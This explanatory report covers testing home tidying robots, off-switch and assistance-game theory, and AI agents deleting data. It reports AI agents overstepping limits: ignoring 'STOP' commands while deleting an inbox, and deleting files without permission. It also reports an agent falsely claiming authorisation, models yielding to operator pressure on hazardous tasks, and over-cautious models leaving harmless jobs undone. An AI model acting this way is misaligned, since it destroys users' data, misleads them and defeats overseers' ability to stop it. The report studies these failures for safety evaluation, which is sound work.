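The robot in a demonstration from *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) is more careful. It waits for someone to leave their desk, then considers what to clear. It reasons that an object's presence on the desk doesn't justify throwing it away, identifies an empty juice bottle as trash, and leaves a laptop and its power bank alone. It sends one message before it acts but doesn't wait for a reply. This is reasonable for a juice bottle, but with the scrap of paper it would give Ana little chance to object, because the robot acts only when she is away.

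Another benchmark, in *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026), tests how well a robot fits a new request into a job it has already started. In ten of its 20 waste episodes, the correct response is to ask for clarification. The system in the paper asks when it is unclear which action the person means or where to carry it out, so it could pass these episodes without considering whether somebody might want the object back.

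*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a November 2026 benchmark, comes closer to testing judgement about disposal, but its waste scenes involve dangerous substances rather than valued belongings. It tested six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary instruction with a hidden hazard, and the safe response is to decline and tell a person. The models faced each task in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator urged it to go ahead up to three times.

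The table shows the three waste and rinsing tasks and a kitchen task in which the robot removes something hard to replace. The last column covers versions of the tasks without the hazard, where the robot should simply have done the job.

| Task | Hazard | Harmful action in chat (percent) | Harmful action in simulator (percent) | Harmless version not completed in simulator (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
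| Empty leftovers into a waste beaker | Bleach would mix with acid | 3 | 5 | 37 |
| Clear used glassware down the sink | One beaker holds dangerous bacteria | 15 | 47 | 10 |
| Rinse a beaker | It holds the same bacteria | 5 | 42 | 33 |
| Peel a tatty label off a canister | The label is the only warning of a corrosive liquid | 10 | 57 | 0 |

Across all eleven tasks, the rate of harmful actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent in the simulator. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10 percent in every setting, but they left many harmless jobs undone. They often stopped to ask where waste should go. Some of the unfinished jobs in the simulator followed a failed movement, so caution doesn't explain all of them.

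The models flagged the danger before acting in 73 percent of the harmful episodes. When a model first declined but later gave way, it did so after the operator's first reassurance in 74 percent of cases, although the operator had added no information about the hazard. If models treat valued objects the same way, a robot might recognise that the paper could matter and still bin it because Ben says it's fine. A separate check, like the one that keeps the robot out of Ben's study, could block disposal until the owner agrees.

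Tests of software agents point to similar weaknesses. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was told to delete everything in a documents folder and did so without asking for confirmation. It also deleted an archive it had just made there, and reported success. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents were sensibly more willing to act when the action was reversible. But in one test with an irreversible cancellation, 63 percent of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B acted ended with a message, sent after the cancellation, that mentioned another possible match. A robot that behaved this way would shred the phone number and then tell Ana about it.

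There seems to be no well-documented case of a home tidying robot throwing out or damaging something a resident valued. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) discusses the danger of 1X's NEO crushing glassware, but as an engineering problem, not an incident. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because few homes have such robots and people may not notice what is missing. With a dated list of everything the robot has thrown out, and photographs where residents allow them, Ana could at least check whether it took the paper.

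## Testing a tidying robot

Before Ana and Ben let a robot clear their coffee table, they need to know how often it puts things in the wrong place and how often it touches things it should leave alone. They can't learn both rates from a single accuracy figure.

### Two robots with the same score

Suppose testers try two robots for an hour each in a room with 50 objects. Each robot may put away 40 of them and should leave the other ten where they are. The first robot moves nearly everything it finds. When the second robot is unsure about an object, it asks or leaves the object alone.

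| Measure | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, all 50 objects | 88 percent | 88 percent |
| Placement accuracy, 40 objects | 95 percent | 85 percent |
| Misplacements | 2 | 2 |
| Objects left undone | 0 | 4 |
| Off-limits items touched | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong disposals | 1 | 0 |
| Questions per hour | 0 | 6 |
| Residents' time (minutes) | 366 | 11 |

The times use the same invented figures as before: two minutes for a misplacement, one minute for an object left out and half a minute for a question. The first robot also moved two off-limits items (one minute each to put back), took apart the Lego car (60 minutes) and threw away the phone number (300 minutes).

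The robots score the same if a tester counts all 50 objects. But the first robot scores ten points higher if only the 40 that needed putting away are counted, even though it wastes six hours of the residents' time.

Some of these counts mean little without a total to compare them with. A robot that left two off-limits items alone has shown much less than one that left 200 alone. Opening a private drawer should count as touching an off-limits item, even if the robot takes nothing out. Wrong disposals should be compared with the total number of things the robot threw out. Things that a resident retrieves from the put-aside box belong in a separate count because retrieving them takes only a few minutes.

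The count of questions per hour should include questions to remote staff. Otherwise, a robot that passes every hard decision to them will seem to need no help. Testers should also report the objects the robot should have put away but didn't, or a robot that does nothing will look perfect.

The residents' time is closest to what Ana and Ben care about, but a short trial measures it badly. If once every 50 evenings a robot throws away something that takes 300 minutes to replace, the average loss is six minutes an evening, but a one-evening trial has a 98 percent chance of missing the mistake. A robot probably touches off-limits items more often than it destroys them, so counting those touches can give an earlier warning.

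### What each kind of test can show

Text benchmarks are the easiest to run. A developer can run thousands of cases after each software change to check whether a language model can find a sensible rule or follow one. But these tests usually give the model an accurate list of objects, whereas a robot has to identify objects using its cameras. *RobotAgentBench: Towards Open-world Robot Autonomy* also argues that tests without physical control show little about how a robot changes its plan when an action fails. A robot would need a new plan, for example, if it dropped Ben's mug on the way to the cabinet.

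Simulated rooms add searching, grasping and failed movements to the test, without the risk of breaking anyone's belongings. However, a virtual object such as a scrap of paper matters to someone only if the designer specifies that it does. Without a record of which objects matter, and to whom, a tester can't count how often the robot interferes with something it should have left alone.

Synthetic residents, such as the ones in APOR, can supply those preferences and answer as many questions as a test requires. The tester knows the right answers and can therefore easily measure how well a robot learns them. But the robot's language model may share assumptions with the model that simulates the resident, and may therefore predict a simulated Ana's wishes more easily than the real Ana's. Using another company's model for the resident would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the two models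 will have learned from much of the same text.

Housekeep and MessySurfaces score robots against the consensus of crowdworkers, which tests only common sense. A robot that scores badly will probably annoy most households on its first day.

Only Ana can judge whether the robot has put her things where she wants them. PARSEC comes fairly close to this by using real people's arrangements, although those people were arranging things they didn't own. Trials with residents are slow and expensive, and residents change their minds and may not notice a loss for months. It therefore makes sense to use the cheaper tests to reject bad robots, and to accept a robot only after a trial with residents.

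### An untidy room in RobotAgentBench

*RobotAgentBench*, from October 2026, is one of the most demanding simulated tests. It reconstructs a real home and varies it to make 50 layouts. In the tidying task, belongings and rubbish lie around the room, and the coffee table may have stains. A typical room has a book, a cap, a remote control, a notebook, a wallet and a glasses case to put away, and a used cup and an empty can to put in the bins.

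The robot receives the household memory, which records where things belong, but no list of jobs. It has to explore, find what is out of place, sort the waste, clean any stains with a brush and leave correctly placed objects alone.

The robot earns points for physical progress on each job, starting when it touches the right object. The final score is the percentage of available points earned, so a robot can score 20 percent without putting away a fifth of the objects. It can lose points by disturbing something it has already placed. The session ends after 120 seconds of simulated time without an increase in the score.

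The researchers tried each system in 30 versions of the room. The table also gives results from a separate test, in which the robot only had to touch the drink, snack, piece of waste or personal item that matched a description.

| System | Choosing the right object (percent) | Tidying the room (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 10.8 | 0.7 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 15.0 | 1.6 |
| Antigravity CLI (Gemini 4 Argon) | 80.0 | 6.0 |
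| Claude Code (Opus 5.5) | 60.0 | 9.5 |
| Codex (GPT-6 Astra) | 38.3 | 17.4 |
| Codex with InternVLA-A1.5 | 73.3 | 17.6 |
| Codex after improving its own tools | 63.3 | 20.7 |

The first two systems are models trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. The next three are coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs to control the robot. The sixth combines the two approaches. In the last, Codex refined its control programs over ten rounds of practice.

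The three basic coding agents' ranking at choosing objects was the reverse of their ranking at tidying, so a test of judgement alone would have put them in the wrong order. Across all four household scenarios, 82.1 percent of the coding agents' identified problems involved movements that were impossible or fell short, and 15.3 percent were errors in code or commands.

Results on a real robot were a little worse. In matched versions of the four scenarios, Codex averaged 8.7 percent in simulation and 6.0 percent in a real home. The two directly trained models scored 2.4 percent or less in both settings.

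The researchers don't report how many correctly placed objects each robot disturbed. Two robots that tidied the same amount could have the same score even if one of them also knocked other things over.

Low scores on tidying tests don't show that a robot won't overstep. A robot that can barely pick up a wallet has few chances to put the wrong wallet away. As robots get better at grasping, they may overstep more often unless their judgement improves too.

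The benchmark could measure some of this with little extra work. In another of its tests, the robot has to find the objects that need attention and touch each one. If there are N of them, it may touch at most N + 2 different objects. Touching a wrong object earns nothing and counts toward the limit. The researchers could publish the number of wrong touches as well as right ones.

### A home trial with planted items

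A trial in a real home should include things that a careless robot is likely to get wrong. Each of these needs a lookalike that the robot should tidy as usual. Otherwise, a robot could pass the trial by doing nothing.

| Planted item | Lookalike | Acceptable with the planted item |
|---|---|---|
| Keepsake: a creased concert ticket | A creased till receipt | Leave it, ask, or use the put-aside box |
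| Borrowed object: a neighbour's baking dish | Ana's own baking dish | Leave it or ask whose it is |
| Project in progress: a half-finished jigsaw | A finished jigsaw, back in its box | Leave it |

The ticket should be a copy, so nobody loses anything if the robot throws it away. The jigsaw should be one that Ben doesn't mind starting again.

Before the robot starts, Ana and Ben should separately write down where each object may go and what the robot must not do to it. People who see a tidy result first may talk themselves into accepting it. If Ana's and Ben's lists conflict over an object, the tester should keep that object in the trial and check whether the robot detects the conflict.

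The tester also has to decide what information to give the robot. Ben might mention in its hearing that the dish belongs next door, as he would to a new housemate. If the robot then puts the dish in Ana's cupboard, it has ignored evidence. The tester might give it no clue that the ticket is a keepsake, but the robot can still detect that it is uncertain about the ticket and put it in the box.

During the session, somebody who hasn't seen the lists should record everything the robot touches, opens or throws away. The residents should step in only to prevent real harm, because correcting the robot partway through would hide what it was about to do. Afterwards, they should put everything right and record how long it takes. The tester should switch off remote control, or log each time an operator takes over and which objects they handle.

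The tester should repeat the test over several evenings, because the robot may handle the planted items correctly by luck, and use different items each evening, because it may remember the earlier ones. A month later, the tester should return with a list of everything the robot threw out and ask the residents what has gone missing.

### How many clean trials are enough

With three planted items an evening, ten evenings give the robot 30 chances to make a mistake. Suppose it makes none. If its true chance of a mistake is p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of no mistakes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

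(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 30 trials without damage, the upper bound on the robot's failure rate is 3 / 30, or about 10 percent. A robot that wrecks one jigsaw in ten could plausibly get through all 30 without wrecking any.

The same formula applies to manufacturers' results. Sunday, a San Francisco Bay Area company that makes a wheeled home robot called Memo, published laundry-folding tests in July 2026. According to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026), 99.1 percent of 785 folds succeeded, including all 98 attempts with shorts. The true failure rate for shorts could still be as high as 3 / 98, or about 3 percent. That rate is acceptable for shorts, since a resident can refold them.

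The earlier calculation put the threshold for throwing things away at about 1 mistake in 3,000. To show that its error rate is below that, a robot would have to make about 9,000 disposals without an error. At ten disposals a day per home, this would take nearly two and a half years in one home, or nine days across a hundred homes.

The robot can put the things it would bin in the put-aside box for the residents to check, so nobody has to lose anything in this test. Checking 90 items at six seconds each takes a household nine minutes. If residents overlook one in ten of the items they want, the trial needs 10,000 items instead of 9,000.

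A robot has to be much better than the threshold to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 1 in 9,000, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 9,000 disposals without a mistake. At 1 in 30,000, the chance is 74 percent. A trial that allows one mistake is easier to pass, but it needs about 14,200 disposals because the upper bound rises to about 4.7 / n.

Mistakes also tend to cluster, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose a robot averages 1 mistake in 3,000 disposals, but makes all of them in the one home in 50 where somebody keeps ticket stubs and old letters. In those homes, it is wrong once in 60 disposals. If the test covers 100 randomly chosen homes with 90 disposals each, this robot will make no mistakes about 21 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Adding more homes helps far more than collecting more disposals from the same ones.

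### Memo in 20 homes

Sunday released results from its first home trial on December 4, 2026. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Memo worked in 20 homes it had never seen, over several weeks that autumn. It handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding missions, or about 15 per mission and 93 per home. Nobody steered it remotely for 99.8 percent of the task time. Sunday calls this the largest deployment of its kind in homes.

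Residents used an app to tell Memo how to sort more than 20 types of clothing into four piles. The robot's model takes these settings as an input, so Sunday doesn't have to retrain it for each household. This is a practical way to handle laundry preferences, and residents can change the settings quickly. As in *RobotAgentBench*, though, the robot didn't have to infer the preferences.

The 99.8 percent figure measures the share of time without remote control, not how many garments Memo folded well or put on the right pile. If Memo puts Ben's shirt on Ana's pile without help, that time still counts as autonomous. The time a resident spends refolding a jumper or picking up a dropped sock also counts as autonomous, because that isn't remote control.

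Measuring help as a share of time can also make it seem rarer than it was. The average intervention lasted just under three minutes. If each mission took an hour, which is only a guess, 0.2 percent of the total time would be about 15 minutes, or at least five interventions. As many as one mission in 24 would then have needed an operator.

The missions gave Memo little opportunity to overstep. Everything in a laundry pile is there to be folded, whereas a coffee table holds some things to move and others to leave. Memo also didn't have to decide whether anything was rubbish. 周's account doesn't include a count of other belongings that Memo moved or damaged.

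The households had also signed up for a waiting list, so they were probably keener on robots than most people. Sunday updated the software about once a week, so the totals combine results from several versions. Memo had no hardware failures, but with only 20 homes, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent of homes over a similar period.

Early in the trial, residents could give Memo instructions but didn't know what it would do next. Sunday later added a live display to the app showing Memo's current task and progress. If Ben were watching a display like that, he could stop a tidying robot before it reached the Lego car.

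In March, Sunday (2026) complained that robot demonstrations are "inherently constrained and designed to impress through the screen". It later proposed a disclosure standard called Solve. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), companies following the standard would state which tasks their robot can do, where they tested them, and how much extra training or human help a new home requires. A standard for tidying robots should also require companies to report what the robot touched, moved or threw out when it shouldn't have.

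### What other home robots do by themselves

Laundry is a popular first chore for robots partly because dropping a garment usually does no damage, as the roboticist Ayanna Howard points out in 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026). People can also bring the clothes to the robot, so it doesn't have to find its way around the home. Weave Robotics sells a stationary folding robot, Isaac 0, that already works in some Bay Area homes, according to the research company Sacra. Morgan's *Forget the LG CLOiD* (2026) reports that Weave was taking pre-orders for a newer model, Isaac 1, in July 2026.

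Figure, which makes humanoid robots, tested a wider range of chores in September 2026, including making beds, folding towels and picking things up. Its Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56 percent) in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version without the same general training succeeded in 9 percent. The evaluation was blind, which makes the comparison more convincing.

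Figure's 56 percent is the share of attempts that succeeded, while Sunday's 99.8 percent is the share of time without an operator, so the two aren't comparable. The homes also differed. Adcock (2026), writing for Figure, says that the company rented the ones it used. Rented homes are a poor test of whether a robot handles residents' belongings the way they want, though they are good for testing whether it can cope with an unfamiliar bed.

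The Bot Company plans to start with picking up toys. Its founder, Kyle Vogt, thinks 90 to 95 percent reliability is enough for that, Sacra reports. Vogt is probably right if the errors are toys left on the floor, because a robot that misses one toy in 20 still saves a parent a lot of work. But an error rate of one in 20 is far too high if each error means taking apart something a child has just built.

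1X wants NEO to fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy rooms, but at first it will depend heavily on people. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik reported in July 2026 that NEO was due in American homes late that year, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators would steer it because it couldn't yet work fully on its own. Vargas wrote that it still had to become reliable at working on its own before it could handle everyday chores.

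Accounts differ on how much the operators do. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO in October as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, while Sacra describes remote guidance as a fallback for tasks the robot can't do alone. This matters when judging the robot, because an operator's decision to leave the Lego car alone is evidence of the operator's judgement, not the robot's. Tau Robotics' cleaning service can't show much about a robot's own judgement either, because a person steers every robot.

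Videos often don't make clear whether a robot is acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October for a statement, in the video or on the maker's page, that the robot was acting by itself. Three had one, all from Figure. One was partly labelled, five gave no indication, and the checkers couldn't assess the one from 1X because it had no captions. A buyer should therefore ask the manufacturer what share of the objects an operator handled, as well as what share of the time an operator was in control, and how often the robot touched something it should have left alone.

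## What tidying shows about learning human values

Ana's robot faces a small version of a general problem in AI safety. It has to act for people even though nobody can write down everything they want. One proposal is to build machines that are unsure what people want and treat people's behaviour as evidence about it. Researchers have developed this theory mostly on paper and in simple games, and a home would be a good place to test parts of it.

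### A robot that shares Ana's goal

A robot that watches Ana make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example like this to explain what the robot's goal should be. They describe a game with two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the same reward:

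reward = R(state of the world, human's action, robot's action; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot does well only if the human gets what they want, so it has a reason to find out what that is. Researchers now call this setup an assistance game.

Rewarding the robot for a particular action can go badly wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, which could get the most reward by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, the robot would gain nothing by doing this, because Ana wants a clean floor and doesn't care how much dirt the robot has handled.

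The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, and the robot would probably follow with 90 more, worth 46.8. Making one of each would be worth only 1, but a robot that understood the hint would then make 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, Ana might teach her robot more by putting away one pair of black socks than by hanging up another five black shirts.

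Assistance games are hard to solve, and earlier ones had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant couldn't see the plan and had to infer it from what the other player built. In tests with a simulated player, it cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158, and the pair finished more of the house. It also reduced the work for real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

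In one case the assistant built the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. A tidying robot should learn from Ana's corrections in the same way. But every wrong block in this game lowers the score by one point and takes one action to remove, so the results don't show how such an assistant would handle something it couldn't put back.

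### Why the robot would let Ana stop it

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish the job once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a robot unsure of its goal has a reason to let people switch it off. If Ana turns the robot off, that is evidence that it was about to do something she didn't want. A power cut wouldn't be evidence of her wishes, because she didn't choose it.

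Suppose the robot proposes to clear out a closet. Doing so is worth +10 to Ana if she wants none of the things inside and −30 if some of them matter to her, and the robot assigns equal probability to each case.

| Robot's choice | Things are unwanted | Some things matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear out the closet | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let Ana decide | +10 | 0 | 5 |

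Letting Ana decide is best because she approves the good clear-out and stops the bad one. If she judges wrongly with probability e, the average becomes:

0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−30) = 5 − 20e

This reaches zero when e is 0.25, so the robot should leave the closet alone if Ana is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Most of that loss comes from wrong approvals. If Ana refuses a good clear-out, the result is the same as doing nothing, but if she says yes to everything, the average falls to −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If Ana refuses the good clear-out 27 percent of the time but approves the bad one only 5 percent of the time, for example, letting her decide is still worth about 2.9. Their assumption is reasonable when somebody is paying attention, but it doesn't hold for somebody who taps "yes" to make the questions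 stop.

Whether the robot should let Ana decide also depends on its own confidence. The next table keeps the same values but changes the chance that the clear-out is a good idea. The last column gives the highest error rate at which the robot should still let her decide.

| Chance it is a good idea | Value of acting | Value if Ana decides without mistakes | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | −26 | 1 | 3.6 percent |
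| 50 percent | −10 | 5 | 25 percent |
| 75 percent | 0 | 7.5 | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 6 | 9 | 25 percent |
| 99 percent | 9.6 | 9.9 | 2.9 percent |

At 99 percent confidence, the robot should act without asking if it expects Ana to be wrong more than about 3 percent of the time. That is sensible if the 99 percent is accurate, but dangerous otherwise. A robot made to doubt everything would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers need to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately.

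A robot can be overconfident because its model of Ana leaves something out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports that a robot whose model lacks some of the features a person cares about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. A robot that has no concept of sentimental value might overrule Ana about a ticket stub because it sees no reason to keep it. It would be safer to give the robot too many possible reasons for keeping things than too few.

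The argument for deferring also assumes that Ana knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. Each combination is equally likely.

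| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant whose goals exactly match the person's can have a reason to delete files without permission.

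This reason disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it knows. Ana's robot can come close to that by showing her photographs of what is in the closet, instead of just asking whether to clear it out. But Garber and colleagues also found that limited communication can make the assistant defer less than no communication would, so asking a vague question isn't always better than asking nothing.

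### Why a home is a good place to test the theory

When the robot puts Ana's shirt in the drawer, she can say whether that was right, so researchers can compare what the robot inferred with what she wanted. This comparison is much harder when the goal is something like a good economic policy. Because Ben would often give a different answer, the robot can't do well just by learning what people generally prefer.

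Homes also have many constraints that nobody mentions, such as not knocking over the vase in the path of the 2016 cleaning robot. Tidying therefore tests both whether a robot can learn from what people tell it and whether it can notice that it may be missing something.

Tidying mistakes range from a sock in the wrong drawer to a lost phone number, so researchers can check whether the robot is more careful when a mistake would matter more, and how it responds when Ana stops it. If she takes a concert ticket back out of the bin, a robot that treats this as evidence about her preferences should become more careful with other tickets, while one that has only learned not to touch that ticket will throw out the next one.

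### What a home leaves out

Most tidying mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, so a robot could become quite good at tidying by making hundreds of small mistakes and waiting for complaints. This would not be a safe way to train a system whose first serious mistake might be a disaster.

Ana also understands tidying better than the robot does, so she can judge anything she has time to check. Tidying therefore hardly tests much of the worry about advanced AI, which concerns work that people can't judge even with plenty of time, such as a long computer program that no one fully understands.

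A tidying robot normally has no reason to hide what it has done, either. It could have one if a company trained it on residents' ratings of how tidy the room looked, because pushing everything into a closet would get high ratings from residents who didn't look inside. Garber and colleagues cite research showing that when people see only part of what an AI system does, training on their feedback can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what Ana really wants, so fooling her doesn't by itself increase the robot's reward. But Garber and colleagues also cite work in which an assistant in such a game has a reason to interfere with what the human can observe.

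Success in a home would therefore be weak evidence about systems that know more than the people overseeing them. Failure caused by the robot's judgement, rather than its gripper, would be more worrying, because a system that can't respect a wish Ana could explain in one sentence is unlikely to do better with wishes that nobody can check.

### Is a messy desk a choice or a lapse?

Ana leaves papers all over her desk every night. She may like having them in view, or she may want a clear desk but never get round to tidying it. The robot should leave the papers alone in the first case and offer to file them in the second, but her behaviour is the same in both.

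Watching her for longer won't necessarily help, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide the cause of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly those actions.

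| What Ana wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Papers in view | Does what she wants |
| A clear desk | Keeps putting off the filing |
| Nothing in particular | Leaves papers out from habit |
| A clear desk | Always does the opposite of what she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. An absurd explanation, such as that Ana wants nothing and just happens to act this way, can be at least as simple as the sensible one. Another explanation, about as simple, is that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and always acts against her wants, and a robot that believed this would do the opposite of everything she really wants.

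The robot's inference from the Lego car has the same problem. If Ana is so forgetful that she leaves unwanted things out as often as wanted ones, the robot learns nothing from seeing the car still there.

Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions and argue that designers have to build some into any system that infers preferences. A home robot, for example, could assume that people usually mean what they say when they are calm and have time to think. Ana's answer to a question about her desk would then be good evidence, though not perfect, because people's accounts of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

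The objection rules out learning from behaviour alone, but a robot can combine what it sees with what Ana tells it and with ordinary assumptions about people. Language models have probably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, although nobody has a full list of them. The robot doesn't need to settle every case. If it leaves the desk alone until it can ask, the worst result is that the desk stays untidy for another evening.

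### Preferences and norms

Even if a robot knew Ana's preferences perfectly, they might not be the right thing for it to follow. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on. For a general-purpose assistant, this means behaving as a good assistant would, by recognising its uncertainty, leaving hard choices to the person making them, and respecting other people as well as its user.

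They accept that learning preferences works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. Much of tidying is like this. If Ana wants her socks in the drawer, the robot can put them there without a theory of what makes a good assistant.

The difference matters more when the robot has to consider Ben too. A common way to combine people's preferences is to take a weighted sum. Suppose getting rid of Ben's old guitar is worth +10 to Ana, who wants the space, and −8 to Ben. With equal weights the total is +2, so a robot using this method would throw out the guitar. Most people would say Ana has no right to decide this, however much she wants the space. Tan and colleagues' robot learned ownership norms, and a norm of that kind would give Ben a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a similar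 veto over AI systems that copy their work, even when most users would enjoy those systems.

A defender of preferences could reply that the −8 is too small. Ben probably cares about having a say over his own things, and Ana may want to live in a home where nobody throws out other people's belongings. Adding those preferences could make the total negative. But then the guitar would be safe only if the robot estimated the strength of everyone's feelings correctly. With a veto, the robot only has to know whose guitar it is and whether Ben has agreed.

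Norms also leave gaps, because they don't determine which shelf the mugs go on, and households disagree about matters such as whether a parent may throw out a teenager's old magazines. Someone has to choose the norms, and the robot has to learn them from the same people whose preferences it is trying to learn. A robot therefore needs norms to determine who may decide and what needs permission, and preferences to determine the rest.

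Preferences also change. Ana may resolve in January to own fewer things and regret it by March, and it isn't obvious which preference the robot should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an assistant help her make an informed choice without trying to optimise her life. If she is going through her grandmother's letters, the robot could put them in date order and hold the box, but it shouldn't recommend which ones to keep.

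### Agents that clean up files and mailboxes

Software agents already do a kind of tidying, and they can delete things much faster than a robot can throw them away. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that the more an assistant can do by itself, the more accidents it could cause by misinterpreting instructions.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026), but it began deleting emails anyway. Over the next few minutes she sent it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

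Goldman (2026) reports that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was much larger and filled the agent's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

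Yue had told the agent to propose actions and let her decide, as the off-switch argument recommends. But that instruction existed only in the agent's memory and was later lost. An agent that treated her messages as evidence about her wishes would still have stopped when she wrote "Do not do that". Until agents do this reliably, a separate program, like the check that keeps Ana's robot out of Ben's study, should block deletions that the user hasn't approved.

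Her weeks of successful trials were also a poor guide to the real inbox, just as a robot's success in a rented house is a poor guide to how it will treat Ana's belongings. Formal tests can miss failures that occur in real use. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents exceed their permission and includes data loss among the harms. Its runs last at most five minutes and 35 turns, so it may miss failures that develop over a longer session.

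Agents can also treat a request for suggestions as permission to act, even when they have forgotten nothing. In a simulated case from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a user asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a list of old files that might be worth removing. The model deleted the files and claimed that the user had authorised this. Such behaviour is usually avoidable. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's permission and an acceptable way to do the job. In 86 percent of the tasks, at least one run finished the job without overstepping.

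The advice to separate suggesting from acting and to check permission outside the model therefore carries over well from homes to computers, though knowledge of where Ana keeps her shirts doesn't. Coding agents can also act much faster than home robots. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted more than 460 files a second. At TidyBot's best pace of 15 seconds an object, a robot would need over eight days without a break to throw out as many things, which would give Ana time to notice. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to a type of folder that is really a link to another folder. An agent can delete something through such a link without recognising where it is, a mistake with no close equivalent in tidying a closet.

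A copy can fully replace a deleted file, but not a discarded letter from Ana's grandmother. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through the storage service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

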